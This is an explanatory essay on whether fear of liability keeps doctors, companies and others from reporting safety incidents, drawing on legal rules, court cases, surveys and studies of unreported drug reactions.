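# Does fear of lawsuits keep safety incidents from being reported?

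## How a safety report can become evidence against its author

Hospitals, airlines, drug companies, carmakers and, more recently, AI developers have to decide how to handle news of their own safety failures, and many have a system for doing so. An incident report is an account of a safety failure or near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) sent to an employer, a regulator or a shared database. Reporting differs from disclosure, which means telling the injured person or the public.

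Managers and regulators use safety reports to hold people to account, and safety staff use them to learn what went wrong. These uses conflict, because a person who expects blame has a reason to write less, or nothing. Researchers agree that doctors, for example, report far fewer errors than occur. The reporting gap is the difference between the incidents that occur and those that people report. A common explanation for this gap is fear of lawsuits. *To Err Is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine study that made medical error a national issue in the United States, says litigation could be "a substantial deterrent" to building reporting systems at all.

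That explanation combines three claims: that people say they fear liability, that the fear changes what they report, and that the fear is accurate. Any of them can be true without the others. A surgeon may fear a lawsuit and file the report anyway, or may keep quiet about an error that nobody would have sued over.

### From the report to the courtroom

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an infusion pump company finds in March that the low-battery alarm fails on some units. She writes to her manager, explaining what she saw, which units were affected, what she thinks caused it, and which part the company should replace. The company puts off the change. In September a pump stops without warning, a patient suffers brain damage, and the family sues.

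The family's lawyers do not know that the March report exists. They find it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents, send written questions, and question employees under oath. In US federal courts, Rule 26 in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* lets each side obtain anything relevant to a claim or defence, as long as it is not privileged and the request is proportionate to the case. State courts, which hear most malpractice suits, mostly follow similar rules. A document need not be admissible at trial for the other side to get it, so lawyers can use even a report that no jury will see to decide which witnesses to call and what to ask them. The family can also subpoena outsiders, such as a consultant who studied the alarm or the operator of a database to which the company sent a copy.

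The report must meet two more requirements before a jury can see it. It must be relevant, which means only that it makes some element of the case slightly more or less likely. It must also get past the hearsay rule, which generally stops a party from using a statement made outside court to prove that what it asserts is true. But under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a statement by a party's employee on a matter within the scope of the job is not hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. In *Weil v. Citizens Telecom Services Co* (2019), an employment discrimination case, the Ninth Circuit revived a claim about a missed promotion because the trial court had wrongly excluded such a statement. An engineer's report on her own product easily qualifies when it is offered against her employer.

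The family can now use the report's date to help prove negligence, because the company cannot say it did not know about the fault after March. They can also use its content to help prove causation, because the engineer described the same fault that hurt the patient. Reports about other people's injuries can also be used as evidence. The Institute of Medicine describes a case in which a patient injured by a pacemaker implant obtained records of other implants to argue that the hospital had supervised its doctors poorly. In a Florida case over a birth injury, the court let the mother's side see records of the obstetrician's other obese patients, with the names removed, because they might show that the doctor had warning and what had caused the harm.

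A company that knew of a danger and carried on also risks punitive damages, which a jury adds to punish the defendant rather than to compensate the victim. The best-known example involves a 1973 memo in which Ed Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated what deaths from fuel fires cost per vehicle. In the memo, which Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo* reproduces, Ivey assumed about 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each, spread over 41 million vehicles, or roughly $2.40 a vehicle. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury saw the memo in a suit by six people badly burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The jurors also heard that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car. They awarded $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet. GM disputed what the memo meant, and The Auto Channel (1999) published the plaintiffs' lawyer's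 reply to its objections. The judge cut the award to $1.2 billion within weeks, as Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, noted at the time, and Just Auto (2000) reported that GM still appealed.

Ivey's memo was an analysis rather than an incident report, and so was much of the material in the most prominent recent case. In March 2026 lawyers for a 20-year-old woman showed a Los Angeles jury internal documents in which Meta's executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Jurors voted 10 to 2 that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They awarded $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury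 Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, said they would appeal. Many company lawyers would draw the same lesson as the business reporter Jonathan Vanian, who wrote in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (2026) that the work of a firm's own researchers "can become a liability".

Governments can bring similar cases. In the same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, in part by misleading the public about safety, and ordered it to pay $375 million, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reported. The state's attorney general also planned to seek changes to the design of Facebook and Instagram in a second phase of the trial, according to The American Prospect (2026).

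These cases prove that a safety report can be used against its author, but they are little guide to how often this happens, because they are famous for ending in large verdicts. The Institute of Medicine found that nobody had ever subpoenaed data from a national system for reporting medication errors. The system's director still considered a subpoena a significant risk, and thought the risk probably contributed to substantial under-reporting.

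### What the law keeps out of court

Lawmakers and regulators have three main tools for protecting reports, and they do different things.

A privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain communications out of discovery and out of court. Nearly every US state has one for peer review, in which doctors examine each other's work, but its scope varies widely. Conversations with a lawyer are also privileged, but a report loses that protection once the company sends it to an outside database. A related rule protects papers that a party prepares in anticipation of a lawsuit. It would do little for the pump engineer, who wrote in March, when no lawsuit was expected. Some states also treat hospital incident reports as ordinary business records, which the rule doesn't cover. Even where the rule applies, a court can order a party to hand over the papers if the other side has a substantial need for them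 and no reasonable substitute, but it must still protect the lawyers' opinions and theories.

Congress went further for hospitals in 2005, when the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act gave a full federal privilege to safety information that providers report to a patient safety organisation, a body that collects and studies such reports (Relias Media, *Patient safety legislation removes reporting barriers*). The Institute of Medicine had asked for such legislation five years earlier, after finding that state protections often lapsed when data was shared outside the hospital.

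Legal protection for a safety report rarely covers the facts of the event it describes. Courts that shield a hospital's self-criticism commonly shield only the analysis, so a plaintiff can still learn who was in the room and whether the equipment worked. The family in the pump case could question the engineer about what she saw, whether or not her report was protected.

A use restriction is narrower than a privilege. It bars the use of a report as evidence against the person who made it, while leaving the underlying facts usable. A safe harbour is a promise that those who report on set terms will face reduced penalties or none. American aviation has both, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, sets them side by side. Pilots, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names. The FAA undertakes not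 to use the reports in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. That is the use restriction, and if the FAA hears of the same violation from another source it can still act. The safe harbour then softens the result. Even if the FAA finds a violation, it will impose no fine and suspend no licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the person was unqualified;
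- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
- the person can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she knew or should have known of it.

All of this concerns the FAA's own enforcement. The circular contains no promise about private lawsuits.

### Who is exposed, and to whom

"Fear of liability" can describe different situations. A doctor may be sued by name, but an engineer usually is not. In the General Motors and Meta cases, the juries made the companies pay. An engineer is more likely to worry about her job, or about her standing with colleagues who would have preferred a phone call to a written report. The company faces liability exposure, the expected cost of private lawsuits and government enforcement arising from an incident. Legal protection for the company may therefore do nothing for the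 employee who decides whether to write anything down.

The risk also depends on who receives the report. A report to an employer creates a document that a plaintiff may later demand. A report to a regulator may lead to an investigation without a lawsuit. Pilots seem to have feared this, since they did not fully trust the aviation reporting scheme until it moved from the FAA, which can punish them, to NASA, which cannot. A public statement exposes a company to lost customers and a lower share price even if nobody sues. In court, a judge can limit that damage by sealing documents or restricting who sees them, but only for good cause.

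Writers on medical error have long distinguished the fear of lawsuits from the fear of repercussions at work. *Why error reporting systems should be voluntary*, an article in a British medical journal, lists legal discovery, repercussions for the individual or organisation, and the false belief that errors measure a practitioner's competence as separate barriers to reporting. A hospital could therefore remove the legal barrier without making a nurse any less afraid of her supervisor.

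### Reasons for silence that have nothing to do with lawsuits

Incidents may go unreported for reasons other than fear. Reporting takes time and money, and a nurse at the end of a shift may skip a form that takes twenty minutes. She may not know that she has a duty to report, or where to send the form. It can be unclear whether an event counts as an incident, for example when a pump alarm sounds ten seconds late and nobody is hurt. Often nobody detects the event, because staff attribute the patient's decline to the illness. Some people also doubt that a report will do any good.

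That last doubt can be reasonable. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter from a University of Glasgow handbook, concedes that many reports only remind operators of hazards they already understand but struggle to avoid, and that the money for a reporting system might instead pay for safety improvements.

Each of these explanations calls for a different remedy, and a new legal privilege would address none of them. A shorter form makes reporting quicker, training helps people who don't know whether or how to report, a clearer definition makes it easier to tell what counts as an incident, and better monitoring catches incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed. Feedback may help persuade people who doubt that reporting is useful.

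### When silence is cheaper

Suppose the pump maker is deciding whether to tell the regulator about the alarm. The figures here are invented. If it reports, it has a 30% chance of paying a $10 million award, for an expected cost of $3 million. If it keeps quiet and the event comes to light anyway, the award will be $20 million, because the jury will punish the concealment as well as the fault.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $3 million, while staying silent costs $20 million if the incident comes out. Silence then has a lower expected cost than reporting if the chance of exposure is below 15%. At a 10% chance, the expected cost of silence is $2 million, and at 20% it is $4 million. The same law and the same awards can therefore encourage a company to report or to stay silent, depending on how likely the incident is to come out.

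The company acts on its estimates of these numbers, which may be wrong. If the true chance of an award after reporting is 30% but its lawyers put it at 60%, reporting seems to cost $6 million and the break-even chance of exposure rises to 30%. With a true 20% chance of exposure, the company would then stay silent, even though silence would cost it $1 million more, on average, than reporting. Exaggerated fear can suppress reports just as accurate fear can, but the remedy might be better legal advice rather than a new law.

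### What would show that fear causes silence

Showing that fear of liability keeps people from reporting requires a case where reporting changes when legal exposure changes and other things stay the same. Ideally, a hospital would keep the same staff, reporting form and training, and gain only a new legal protection. If its staff then report a larger share of the incidents that occur, fear was holding some of them back. The share matters more than the number of reports, which may rise because more went wrong. In practice, a new protection tends to arrive with a new form and a campaign to use it, and either could raise reporting on its own.

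Survey answers and company documents in which people voice a fear of lawsuits show that the fear exists, but on their own they cannot show whether it keeps incidents from being reported. Schwartz (2013), in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, found no empirical study supporting the claim that the threat of malpractice suits prevents open discussion of errors, and observed that the claim's critics also had little evidence for their own view.

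Schwartz collected several comparisons that count against fear of lawsuits as the main cause. Doctors under-report even in specialties where patients rarely sue. They also under-report in places with no-fault compensation, where an injured patient need not prove negligence. By one account Schwartz cites, doctors in New Zealand, which has such a system, under-report almost as much as those in the United States. A 2003 survey of the fifty American states found about the same level of under-reporting whether or not a state kept its reports confidential.

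If lawsuits explained most of the gap, at least one of these comparisons should show a large difference. None does, which is a real problem for the usual explanation. The comparisons don't rule out some effect of fear, though, because specialties also differ in the errors they make and in how easily those errors are noticed, and New Zealand differs from the United States in far more than its compensation law. "Almost as much" is also consistent with a modest effect. A confidentiality law can't reassure doctors who have never heard of it, so when a reform changes nothing, it may mean that fear was never the obstacle, or only that doctors stayed afraid after the reason for their fear was gone.

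## Surveys: what doctors say keeps them from reporting

Much of the evidence that fear of lawsuits keeps doctors from reporting incidents comes from surveys of doctors. In 2002 Andrew Robinson, an internist at the University of Colorado, and his colleagues mailed a survey to 1,000 doctors in Colorado and 1,000 elsewhere in the United States, asking whether they agreed with statements from the Institute of Medicine's report on medical error. According to CBS News' *Docs And Public At Odds Over Errors*, nearly all the doctors believed that fear of malpractice suits was a barrier to reporting errors and that reporting systems needed greater legal safeguards to be effective.

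Because the statement is about doctors in general, a doctor can agree with it without ever having withheld a report, or after withholding several for another reason, such as tedious forms. Some doctors may also see little point in reporting because they don't think there is a serious problem. Only 35% of the national sample thought quality of care was a significant problem, compared with 68% of the Colorado households that the researchers telephoned.

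### What doctors say would help

Garbutt, Waterman and colleagues (2008), in *Lost opportunities*, asked doctors what would make them more willing to report. They surveyed doctors in Missouri and around Seattle between July 2003 and March 2004, got a 62% response rate, and analysed the answers of 1,082 who treated hospital patients. From a list of possible changes, the doctors chose:

- keeping the information confidential and out of legal discovery (88%);
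- evidence that the hospital would use it to improve its systems (85%);
- a system that does not punish (84%);
- a process that takes less than two minutes (66%); and
- reporting within their own unit or department (53%).

Legal protection narrowly ranked first, but a doctor who wanted to hide a report from her head of department would choose that option as readily as one who wanted to hide it from a plaintiff's lawyer. Many of these doctors may already have had the protection they wanted. Garbutt and colleagues noted that state quality assurance laws generally shielded reports to a hospital's own system from legal discovery, and they recommended informing doctors of this.

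Many doctors also knew little about reporting systems. When asked whether their hospital had a reporting system designed to improve patient safety, 36% said yes, 19% said no and 45% did not know. Doctors who don't know that a system exists aren't avoiding it for fear of lawsuits, but fear could be why they never learned about it. Garbutt and colleagues pointed out that doctors who expect nothing to come of a report have little reason to find out where to send one, and the same could be true of doctors who fear being sued.

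Most of the doctors had reported something at some point. Sixty-eight percent had reported to risk management, the hospital office that handles potential legal claims, making it the most common formal route. Only 14% had reported to a patient safety programme. Fear of lawsuits could have prompted some of these reports while preventing others, because a doctor who expects to be sued has good reason to alert the people who will defend the case.

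The doctors were also more likely to discuss an error with colleagues than to report it to either office. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, since a conversation leaves no document for a lawyer to find, but talking is also quicker than filling out a form.

### What doctors did with their own errors

Kaldjian, Jones and Wu (2008), in *Reporting Medical Errors to Improve Patient Safety*, compared what doctors said they would do about errors with what they had done. They surveyed senior doctors and residents at teaching hospitals in three regions of the United States, and 338 (74%) replied. Asked about hypothetical errors, 73% said they would probably report one that caused minor harm, and 92% said they would probably report one that caused major harm. Yet only 17.8% had ever reported a minor error of their own, and only 3.8% had reported a major one.

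The difference overstates how often doctors fail to report, because a doctor who has never made a major error has had none to report. A fairer comparison is between the doctors who had reported an error and those who admitted keeping one from the hospital (16.9% for minor errors and 3.8% for major ones). By their own account, about as many doctors had withheld an error as had reported one, and some had perhaps done both. Withholding is probably more common than these figures suggest, because doctors forget errors, fail to notice them, or prefer not to admit them even in a survey.

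Only 55% of the doctors knew how to report an error, and only 40% knew which kinds to report. The systematic review *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* describes an earlier survey of 120 American internists with similar results. In that survey, 41% were unfamiliar with their institution's safety process, and only 33% knew how to report an adverse event or a near miss.

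Kaldjian and colleagues also looked for what went along with willingness to report the hypothetical errors. Doctors were more willing if they:

- believed that reporting improves care;
- knew how to report;
- believed in forgiveness; or
- were senior doctors rather than residents.

*Doctors believe in error disclosure, just don't do it* (2008) reports that doctors who had been involved in malpractice cases were no less willing than others to disclose errors. If fear of lawsuits keeps doctors quiet, we might expect those who have been through one to be the most cautious. This is weak evidence, though, because the errors were hypothetical and because doctors who have been through a lawsuit may have learned that they can survive one.

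### Where lawsuits rank among other worries

In *Reasons for not reporting adverse incidents* (1999), Vincent and colleagues asked 42 obstetricians and 156 midwives at two British maternity units about 12 possible reasons for not reporting. An earlier study had found that staff at these units reported less than a quarter of the incidents they were supposed to report, so this is one of the few surveys of people known to under-report. The main reasons were fear that junior staff would get the blame, high workload, and a belief that the particular case did not warrant a report.

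The staff held that last belief about incidents on the units' official list. Almost all (96%) said they would always report a mother's death, but fewer than 40% said the same about a baby's unexpected admission to special care. Nearly 30% did not know how to find the list.

Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, adapted the same questionnaire for six hospitals in South Australia. Between November 2001 and June 2003, 186 doctors and 587 nurses, more than 70% of each group, rated 19 possible reasons for not reporting. Among doctors, 58% agreed that they never got feedback, 54% that the form took too long, and 51% that the incident was too trivial. Nurses also put lack of feedback first, followed by seeing no point in reporting near misses and forgetting to report when the ward was busy. Neither group considered legal consequences a major obstacle.

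Staff who reported incidents through these hospitals' reporting system had statutory immunity. That may be why so few respondents worried about the law. If so, legal protection does reduce the fear. But about 35% of the doctors had never completed an incident report, and fewer than half knew how to get the form, compared with 88% of nurses. Evans and colleagues also suspected that some respondents had hidden their fears because they worried about being identified, even though the survey was anonymous.

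A 2023 survey of 211 cancer-care staff, *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, produced almost the opposite ranking. 59% said they worried about legal action, just behind the 61% who did not want to get into trouble. Only 34% complained about lack of feedback, and the same share said the electronic form took too long. So the rank of legal fear depends heavily on where researchers ask, and probably on local law and what staff believe about it.

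Other recent surveys do little to settle the ranking. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (Anderson, Stephens and colleagues, 2024) surveyed surgeons at the University of Kentucky in September 2022, and 39 of 116 responded. Two-thirds felt that when an incident is reported, the person is written up rather than the problem, and 64% said they heard too little about what changed afterwards. Nine of the 15 residents disagreed that staff felt comfortable speaking up when a senior colleague did something unsafe. Worry about litigation was one of 14 reasons for not reporting that respondents could choose, but the paper doesn't give the number who chose it. Anderson and colleagues named lack of feedback, confusion about what to report, and fear of reporting people in authority as the leading reasons.

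*Understanding Engagement With Incident Reporting Systems Among NHS Healthcare Professionals* (Mahajan, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 73 staff at one large British hospital, 44 of them doctors. Staff said they were unsure what to report, lacked time, and feared repercussions. Nearly all knew the reporting system, but 29 had never been trained in it, and more than a quarter associated it with complaints rather than learning. The researchers recruited partly through WhatsApp groups, so the people who answered may have had stronger views than most. Staff at a radiation oncology service named the time reporting takes as their biggest obstacle in both 2019 and 2021, according to *Learning in radiation oncology*. *Attitudes toward patients' safety among healthcare professionals in the United Arab Emirates* found that uncertainty about the process was a notable barrier among 629 mostly young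 health workers.

Fear does appear in most of these surveys, but it is more often fear of blame, discipline or senior colleagues than of a courtroom.

### American and Canadian doctors

If lawsuits affect how doctors handle errors, doctors who face fewer lawsuits should handle them differently. Canadian doctors are about one-fifth as likely to be sued as American doctors, according to American Medical News' *Medical errors* (2006). In *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients*, Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in Canada, Missouri and Washington, with a response rate of 62.9%. At the time, the American Medical Association classed both states as being in a malpractice crisis. Garbutt and colleagues later used the American part of this survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence about American doctors.

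American and Canadian doctors gave similar answers. Among surgeons, 66% of the Americans and 65% of the Canadians had told a patient about an error. Overall, 98% of doctors supported telling patients about serious errors, 74% thought it would be very difficult, and 58% had done it. Doctors who thought a lawsuit was likely were no less supportive than those who thought it unlikely. Gallagher told American Medical News that these attitudes may come "much more strongly from the culture of medicine" than from the malpractice environment.

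With 98% of doctors in favor of disclosing serious errors, a yes-or-no answer could show little difference between the two countries, but the strength of support did differ. After allowing for other factors, Gallagher and colleagues found that the odds of stronger support were 1.43 times as high among Canadians as among Americans. *Choosing your words carefully*, a companion paper on what doctors would say to a patient in particular cases, also found that Canadians disclosed more. A modest effect of the legal climate could explain these differences, but so could differences in medical training or manners.

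The companion paper also shows that doctors' stated support for disclosure can be a poor guide to what they would say. Surgeons were somewhat more likely than other doctors to express strong support for disclosing serious errors. But when they had to choose their words, only 19% of surgical specialists would have explicitly mentioned the error, compared with 58% of medical specialists.

The finding about lawsuit estimates is less decisive than it seems, because a doctor deciding whether to speak has to consider whether speaking makes a lawsuit more likely, not how likely a lawsuit is in general. An obstetrician, for example, might expect to be sued whatever she says. Doctors who thought disclosure made patients less likely to sue had 1.58 times the odds of supporting it more strongly, the largest association Gallagher and colleagues listed. The belief may have reassured them, or doctors who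 already favoured openness may have preferred to think it was safe.

### Does the fear follow the risk?

Another weakness of the comparison with Canada is that doctors act on the risk of a lawsuit they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. The comparison can show that attitudes are similar where the actual risk differs, but if Canadian doctors are nearly as afraid of lawsuits as American ones, fear could be keeping both groups from reporting.

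Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues (2010), in *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms*, found that doctors can fear lawsuits almost equally in states with very different levels of risk. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of American doctors and compared their concern about malpractice with objective measures of risk in their states, such as insurance premiums and the chance of a paid claim. Doctors in the lowest-risk states faced less than a third of the risk in the highest-risk states, but their concern was only 4.3 points lower on a 100-point scale, according to *Tort reform doesn't alleviate doctors' fear* (2011).

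Differences between states with and without common tort reforms (laws that limit lawsuits or damages) were also modest. Some reforms, such as caps on total damages, were associated with lower concern, but the results were mixed.

Carrier and colleagues suggested that doctors overestimate the chance of "dread risks", which are rare but devastating. David Katz, one of the researchers, offered two other explanations: most doctors lack the information to judge their risk, and they see the malpractice system as unfair and arbitrary. His colleague James Reschovsky told Cantlupe (2010), in *Fear of Malpractice Litigation*, that doctors experience being sued as "a great affront". If doctors dread the accusation itself, insurance premiums are a poor measure of what they have to lose. A scale of worry also can't show by itself that a doctor's estimate is wrong, because it doesn't measure how likely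 the doctor thinks a lawsuit is.

Doctors' fear partly reflects their risk. Emergency doctors and obstetricians, whose specialties attract more claims, were more worried than others. But the link between risk and fear across states was weak, so a legal reform meant to encourage reporting can reduce doctors' exposure without making them much less afraid. Neither this survey nor the Canadian comparison measured how many incidents doctors reported to their hospitals.

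Doctors also fear the error itself. Ostrovsky, Novack and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Emergency Clinicians About Medical Errors Resulting in Patient Harm*, surveyed emergency department staff across Massachusetts between January and September 2020. They analysed answers from 1,122 people, about 70% of them doctors and the rest advanced practice clinicians, and more than 75% of each group responded. Participants rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree): that in daily practice they feared making a mistake that harmed a patient, and that they feared making one that got them sued.

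The average score was 4.40 for fear of harming a patient and 3.40 for fear of being sued, the latter just on the disagreeing side of the scale's midpoint. Fear of harming a patient was the stronger of the two among doctors and other clinicians, men and women, and experienced and inexperienced respondents. Both fears were weaker among people with more years of practice.

Ostrovsky and colleagues studied why clinicians order too many tests and did not ask about reporting. But they found that fear of hurting a patient and fear of lawsuits went together, with a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. Someone who is distressed at having hurt a patient is therefore also likely to say that lawsuits worry them. If that person doesn't report an incident, a survey only about lawsuits will make fear of lawsuits look like the reason.

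Kaldjian reviewed more than 300 papers on why doctors do or do not admit errors to patients. He said in *Malpractice fear only one barrier to disclosing errors* (2006) that even if malpractice suits disappeared, "you still have an enormous hurdle for physicians", because they would still have to face having hurt someone they meant to help.

### From a stated barrier to a demonstrated one

A barrier that people name when asked (a stated barrier) may not be one whose removal changes what they report (a demonstrated barrier), for several reasons.

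Survey respondents choose from the reasons that researchers offer them, and the form of the question can change how those reasons rank. The 2026 paper *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, for example, covers 232 nurses who had not reported their own contact with patients' blood or other body fluids. When they rated each reason separately, 45% strongly endorsed fear of being blamed or judged careless, and 38% strongly endorsed a process that was too long or complicated. When they had to name the single most important reason, 32 chose the process, 29 chose fear of blame, and another 29 said they had not known how or where to report.

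It is also easier for doctors to blame lawyers than to admit to embarrassment or to not bothering. *Physician attitudes and practices related to voluntary error and near-miss reporting* (2014), a survey of 274 staff at four academic radiation oncology centres with a response rate of 81.3%, asked which worries people had and tested which ones went along with less reporting. Doctors were more worried than their colleagues about liability, but also about embarrassment, their department's reputation and getting colleagues into trouble. Embarrassment was the critical barrier in the statistical analysis. People who did not feel it were 2.5 times more likely to report minor errors and 4.5 times more likely to report major near misses. However, respondents described their own reporting, and embarrassed people may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

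Embarrassment, or something like it, can keep people from reporting even when they face no punishment. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* describes a chemical plant whose near-miss system guaranteed that nobody would suffer for reporting. Operators still left out their own mistakes when they had corrected them, even though no harm had followed. The researchers had to start a diary study to find out why.

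Many surveys, including Gallagher's, are about disclosure to patients, but people often cite them as if they were about incident reports. *Transparency when things go wrong* (Bell, White and Yi, 2015) found that doctors express similar attitudes to telling patients, colleagues and institutions. But doctors' behavior differed in a companion survey that Kaldjian's team published in 2007, in which 41% had told a patient about a minor error and 18% had reported one to their hospital.

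These doctors had more often told the patient about an error than reported it to the hospital, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of lawsuits is the main obstacle. A patient who learns of an error can sue over it, but may never hear of an incident report. A doctor worried mainly about lawsuits should therefore be more willing to tell the hospital than the patient. Fear of lawsuits could still explain the pattern, because a conversation need not leave a document behind, and two-thirds of the doctors in Gallagher's survey believed that admitting a serious error reduces the risk of a lawsuit. Kaldjian suggested a simpler explanation, that doctors may see more value in talking to a patient than in filling in a report. In *Physicians still resist full disclosure of errors*, doctors compared reporting to sending a message into "a black hole".

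Even an honest and accurate survey answer does not show how many reports a barrier prevents. A doctor might fear lawsuits, not know where the form is, and have only ten minutes before her next patient. She can truthfully name the fear, but removing it would not produce a report, because either of the other obstacles is enough to stop her. Surveys can also understate the fear's importance. If only one doctor in ten keeps quiet for legal reasons, the fear will look unimportant, even if those doctors are keeping quiet about the worst injuries.

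Surveys can get closer to an effect by changing one feature of a situation and seeing whether the answers change. In *Barriers to incident reporting in a healthcare system*, Lawton and Parker (2002) gave 315 doctors, nurses and midwives in England descriptions of incidents with a good, poor or bad outcome for the patient, and asked how likely they were to report each one to a senior member of staff. Doctors were particularly reluctant to report. Researchers could use the same design to test liability directly, by telling half the participants that the law protects their report and the other half that a court could order its release. The answers would still be hypothetical, though, and far more of Kaldjian's doctors said they would make a report in a hypothetical case than had made a real one.

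## Counts of unreported harm and the reasons recorded for it

Researchers can measure under-reporting without asking anyone to admit to it. They look for harm themselves, often by reviewing patients' records, and then check how many of the events they found are in the reporting system. The under-reporting rate is the share of those events missing from it.

Suppose a pharmacist reads the records of 500 hospital patients and finds 40 harmful reactions to drugs. The regulator's database has reports of three. The other 37 are missing, so the under-reporting rate is 37 ÷ 40, or 92.5%. If the pharmacist had read less carefully and found only the 20 most obvious reactions, including the same three, the rate would have been 17 ÷ 20, or 85%. A more thorough search can therefore make doctors look worse even though their reporting hasn't changed.

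Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies of spontaneous reporting from 12 countries. In spontaneous reporting, a regulator relies on doctors, patients or companies to send in suspected harms. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%.

More recent papers repeat this estimate. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of reactions reported at 6–10%. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) says that more than 94% go unreported, although 94% was the median in the original estimate, not the minimum. Both papers cite Hazell and Shakir, so the usual figure is 20 years old and based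 on even older studies.

In five general practice studies, Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 95% for all drug reactions but 80% for the more serious ones, so doctors reported serious reactions about four times as often. We might expect the opposite if fear of lawsuits were the main obstacle, because patients are more likely to sue over serious reactions. In five hospital studies, however, the rate for serious reactions was still 95%. Across 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

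The general practice figures are only weak evidence against fear as the main cause. Serious reactions are easier to notice and more obviously worth reporting, so doctors could report more of them and still leave some unreported for legal reasons.

An under-reporting rate also includes reactions that nobody recognized at the time. A pharmacist with time to read a whole record may link a patient's fall to a new blood-pressure drug when the doctor on the ward did not.

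### Inman's list

Researchers often sort the reasons for not reporting drug reactions using a list that the British drug-safety specialist William Inman proposed in 1976 and later revised. They call it the "seven deadly sins", although García-Abeijon and colleagues describe it as having nine. One of the reasons on the list is fear of involvement in a lawsuit.

García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed 65 studies, published between 2007 and 2021, of why health professionals do not report drug reactions. They matched the reasons in each study to Inman's list, adding categories where they needed them. The main ones were:

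| Reason | What it covers | Studies that recorded it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognising a reaction, or not knowing what, where or how to report | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, forgetting, putting it off | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency | Believing that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
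| Insecurity | Believing it is nearly impossible to be sure the drug was the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| No form | Not having a reporting form when it is needed | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Legal aspects | Fear of involvement in a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| Payment | Believing that reporting should be paid | 21.5% | 22.2% |
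| Fear | Fear of harming the patient, damaging relationships or breaching confidentiality | 10.8% | 24.5% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing after an earlier report | 9.2% | 29.4% |

Fear of lawsuits appeared as a reason for not reporting in 19 of the review's 65 studies, and in about the same proportion of the stronger half (9 of 32). It ranked 13th of 16 categories, below wanting to be paid, by the average share of respondents who gave each reason.

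In the table, 86% of studies recorded ignorance as a reason for not reporting, and 29% recorded lawsuits. These percentages don't measure how much of the reporting gap each reason causes. A study can record several reasons, so the figures for all 16 categories add up to more than 500%.

Counting how many studies mention a reason can also mislead about which reasons matter most. In a hypothetical set of ten surveys of 100 doctors each, two doctors in every survey say they don't know where to send the form, and 60 in each of four surveys say they fear a lawsuit. Ignorance then appears in 100% of the surveys and fear in 40%, but only 2% of the doctors gave ignorance as a reason, while 24% gave fear.

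The share of respondents who gave each reason is therefore more informative, though it doesn't show how much underreporting each reason explains either. Respondents could often give more than one reason, and a doctor who withheld one report counts as much as one who withheld fifty. A reason can also be missing from a study because nobody asked about it. Lack of feedback appeared as a reason in only six studies, but an average of 29.4% of respondents in those studies gave it.

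The counts also depend on how broad each category is. "Ignorance" covers failing to recognise a reaction, not knowing that it should be reported and not knowing how, while "legal aspects" covers a single worry. A more generous count would add the seven studies that recorded fear as a separate category and the six that recorded worries about confidentiality. That would bring the total to at most 32 of 65 studies, still well behind ignorance and lethargy.

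### Where the studies come from

The review may not settle how much fear of lawsuits affects reporting. Two-thirds of its studies come from Asia and Africa. Only five come from the Americas, including one from Brazil and one from Quebec, so the review contains little evidence from the United States, where fear of malpractice suits is most often blamed for unreported incidents. The most studied group was pharmacists, who don't usually make the decisions that lead to malpractice suits.

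Most of the studies are also surveys, with the usual weaknesses of surveys of doctors' reporting. None of the 65 described the people who failed to respond, and people who don't answer a questionnaire about reporting may well not file reports either. Only three were case-control studies, which compare people who had reported a reaction with people who had not, and so come closer to showing which attitudes go along with not reporting. In two studies, the country had no system for collecting reports when researchers asked people why they did not report.

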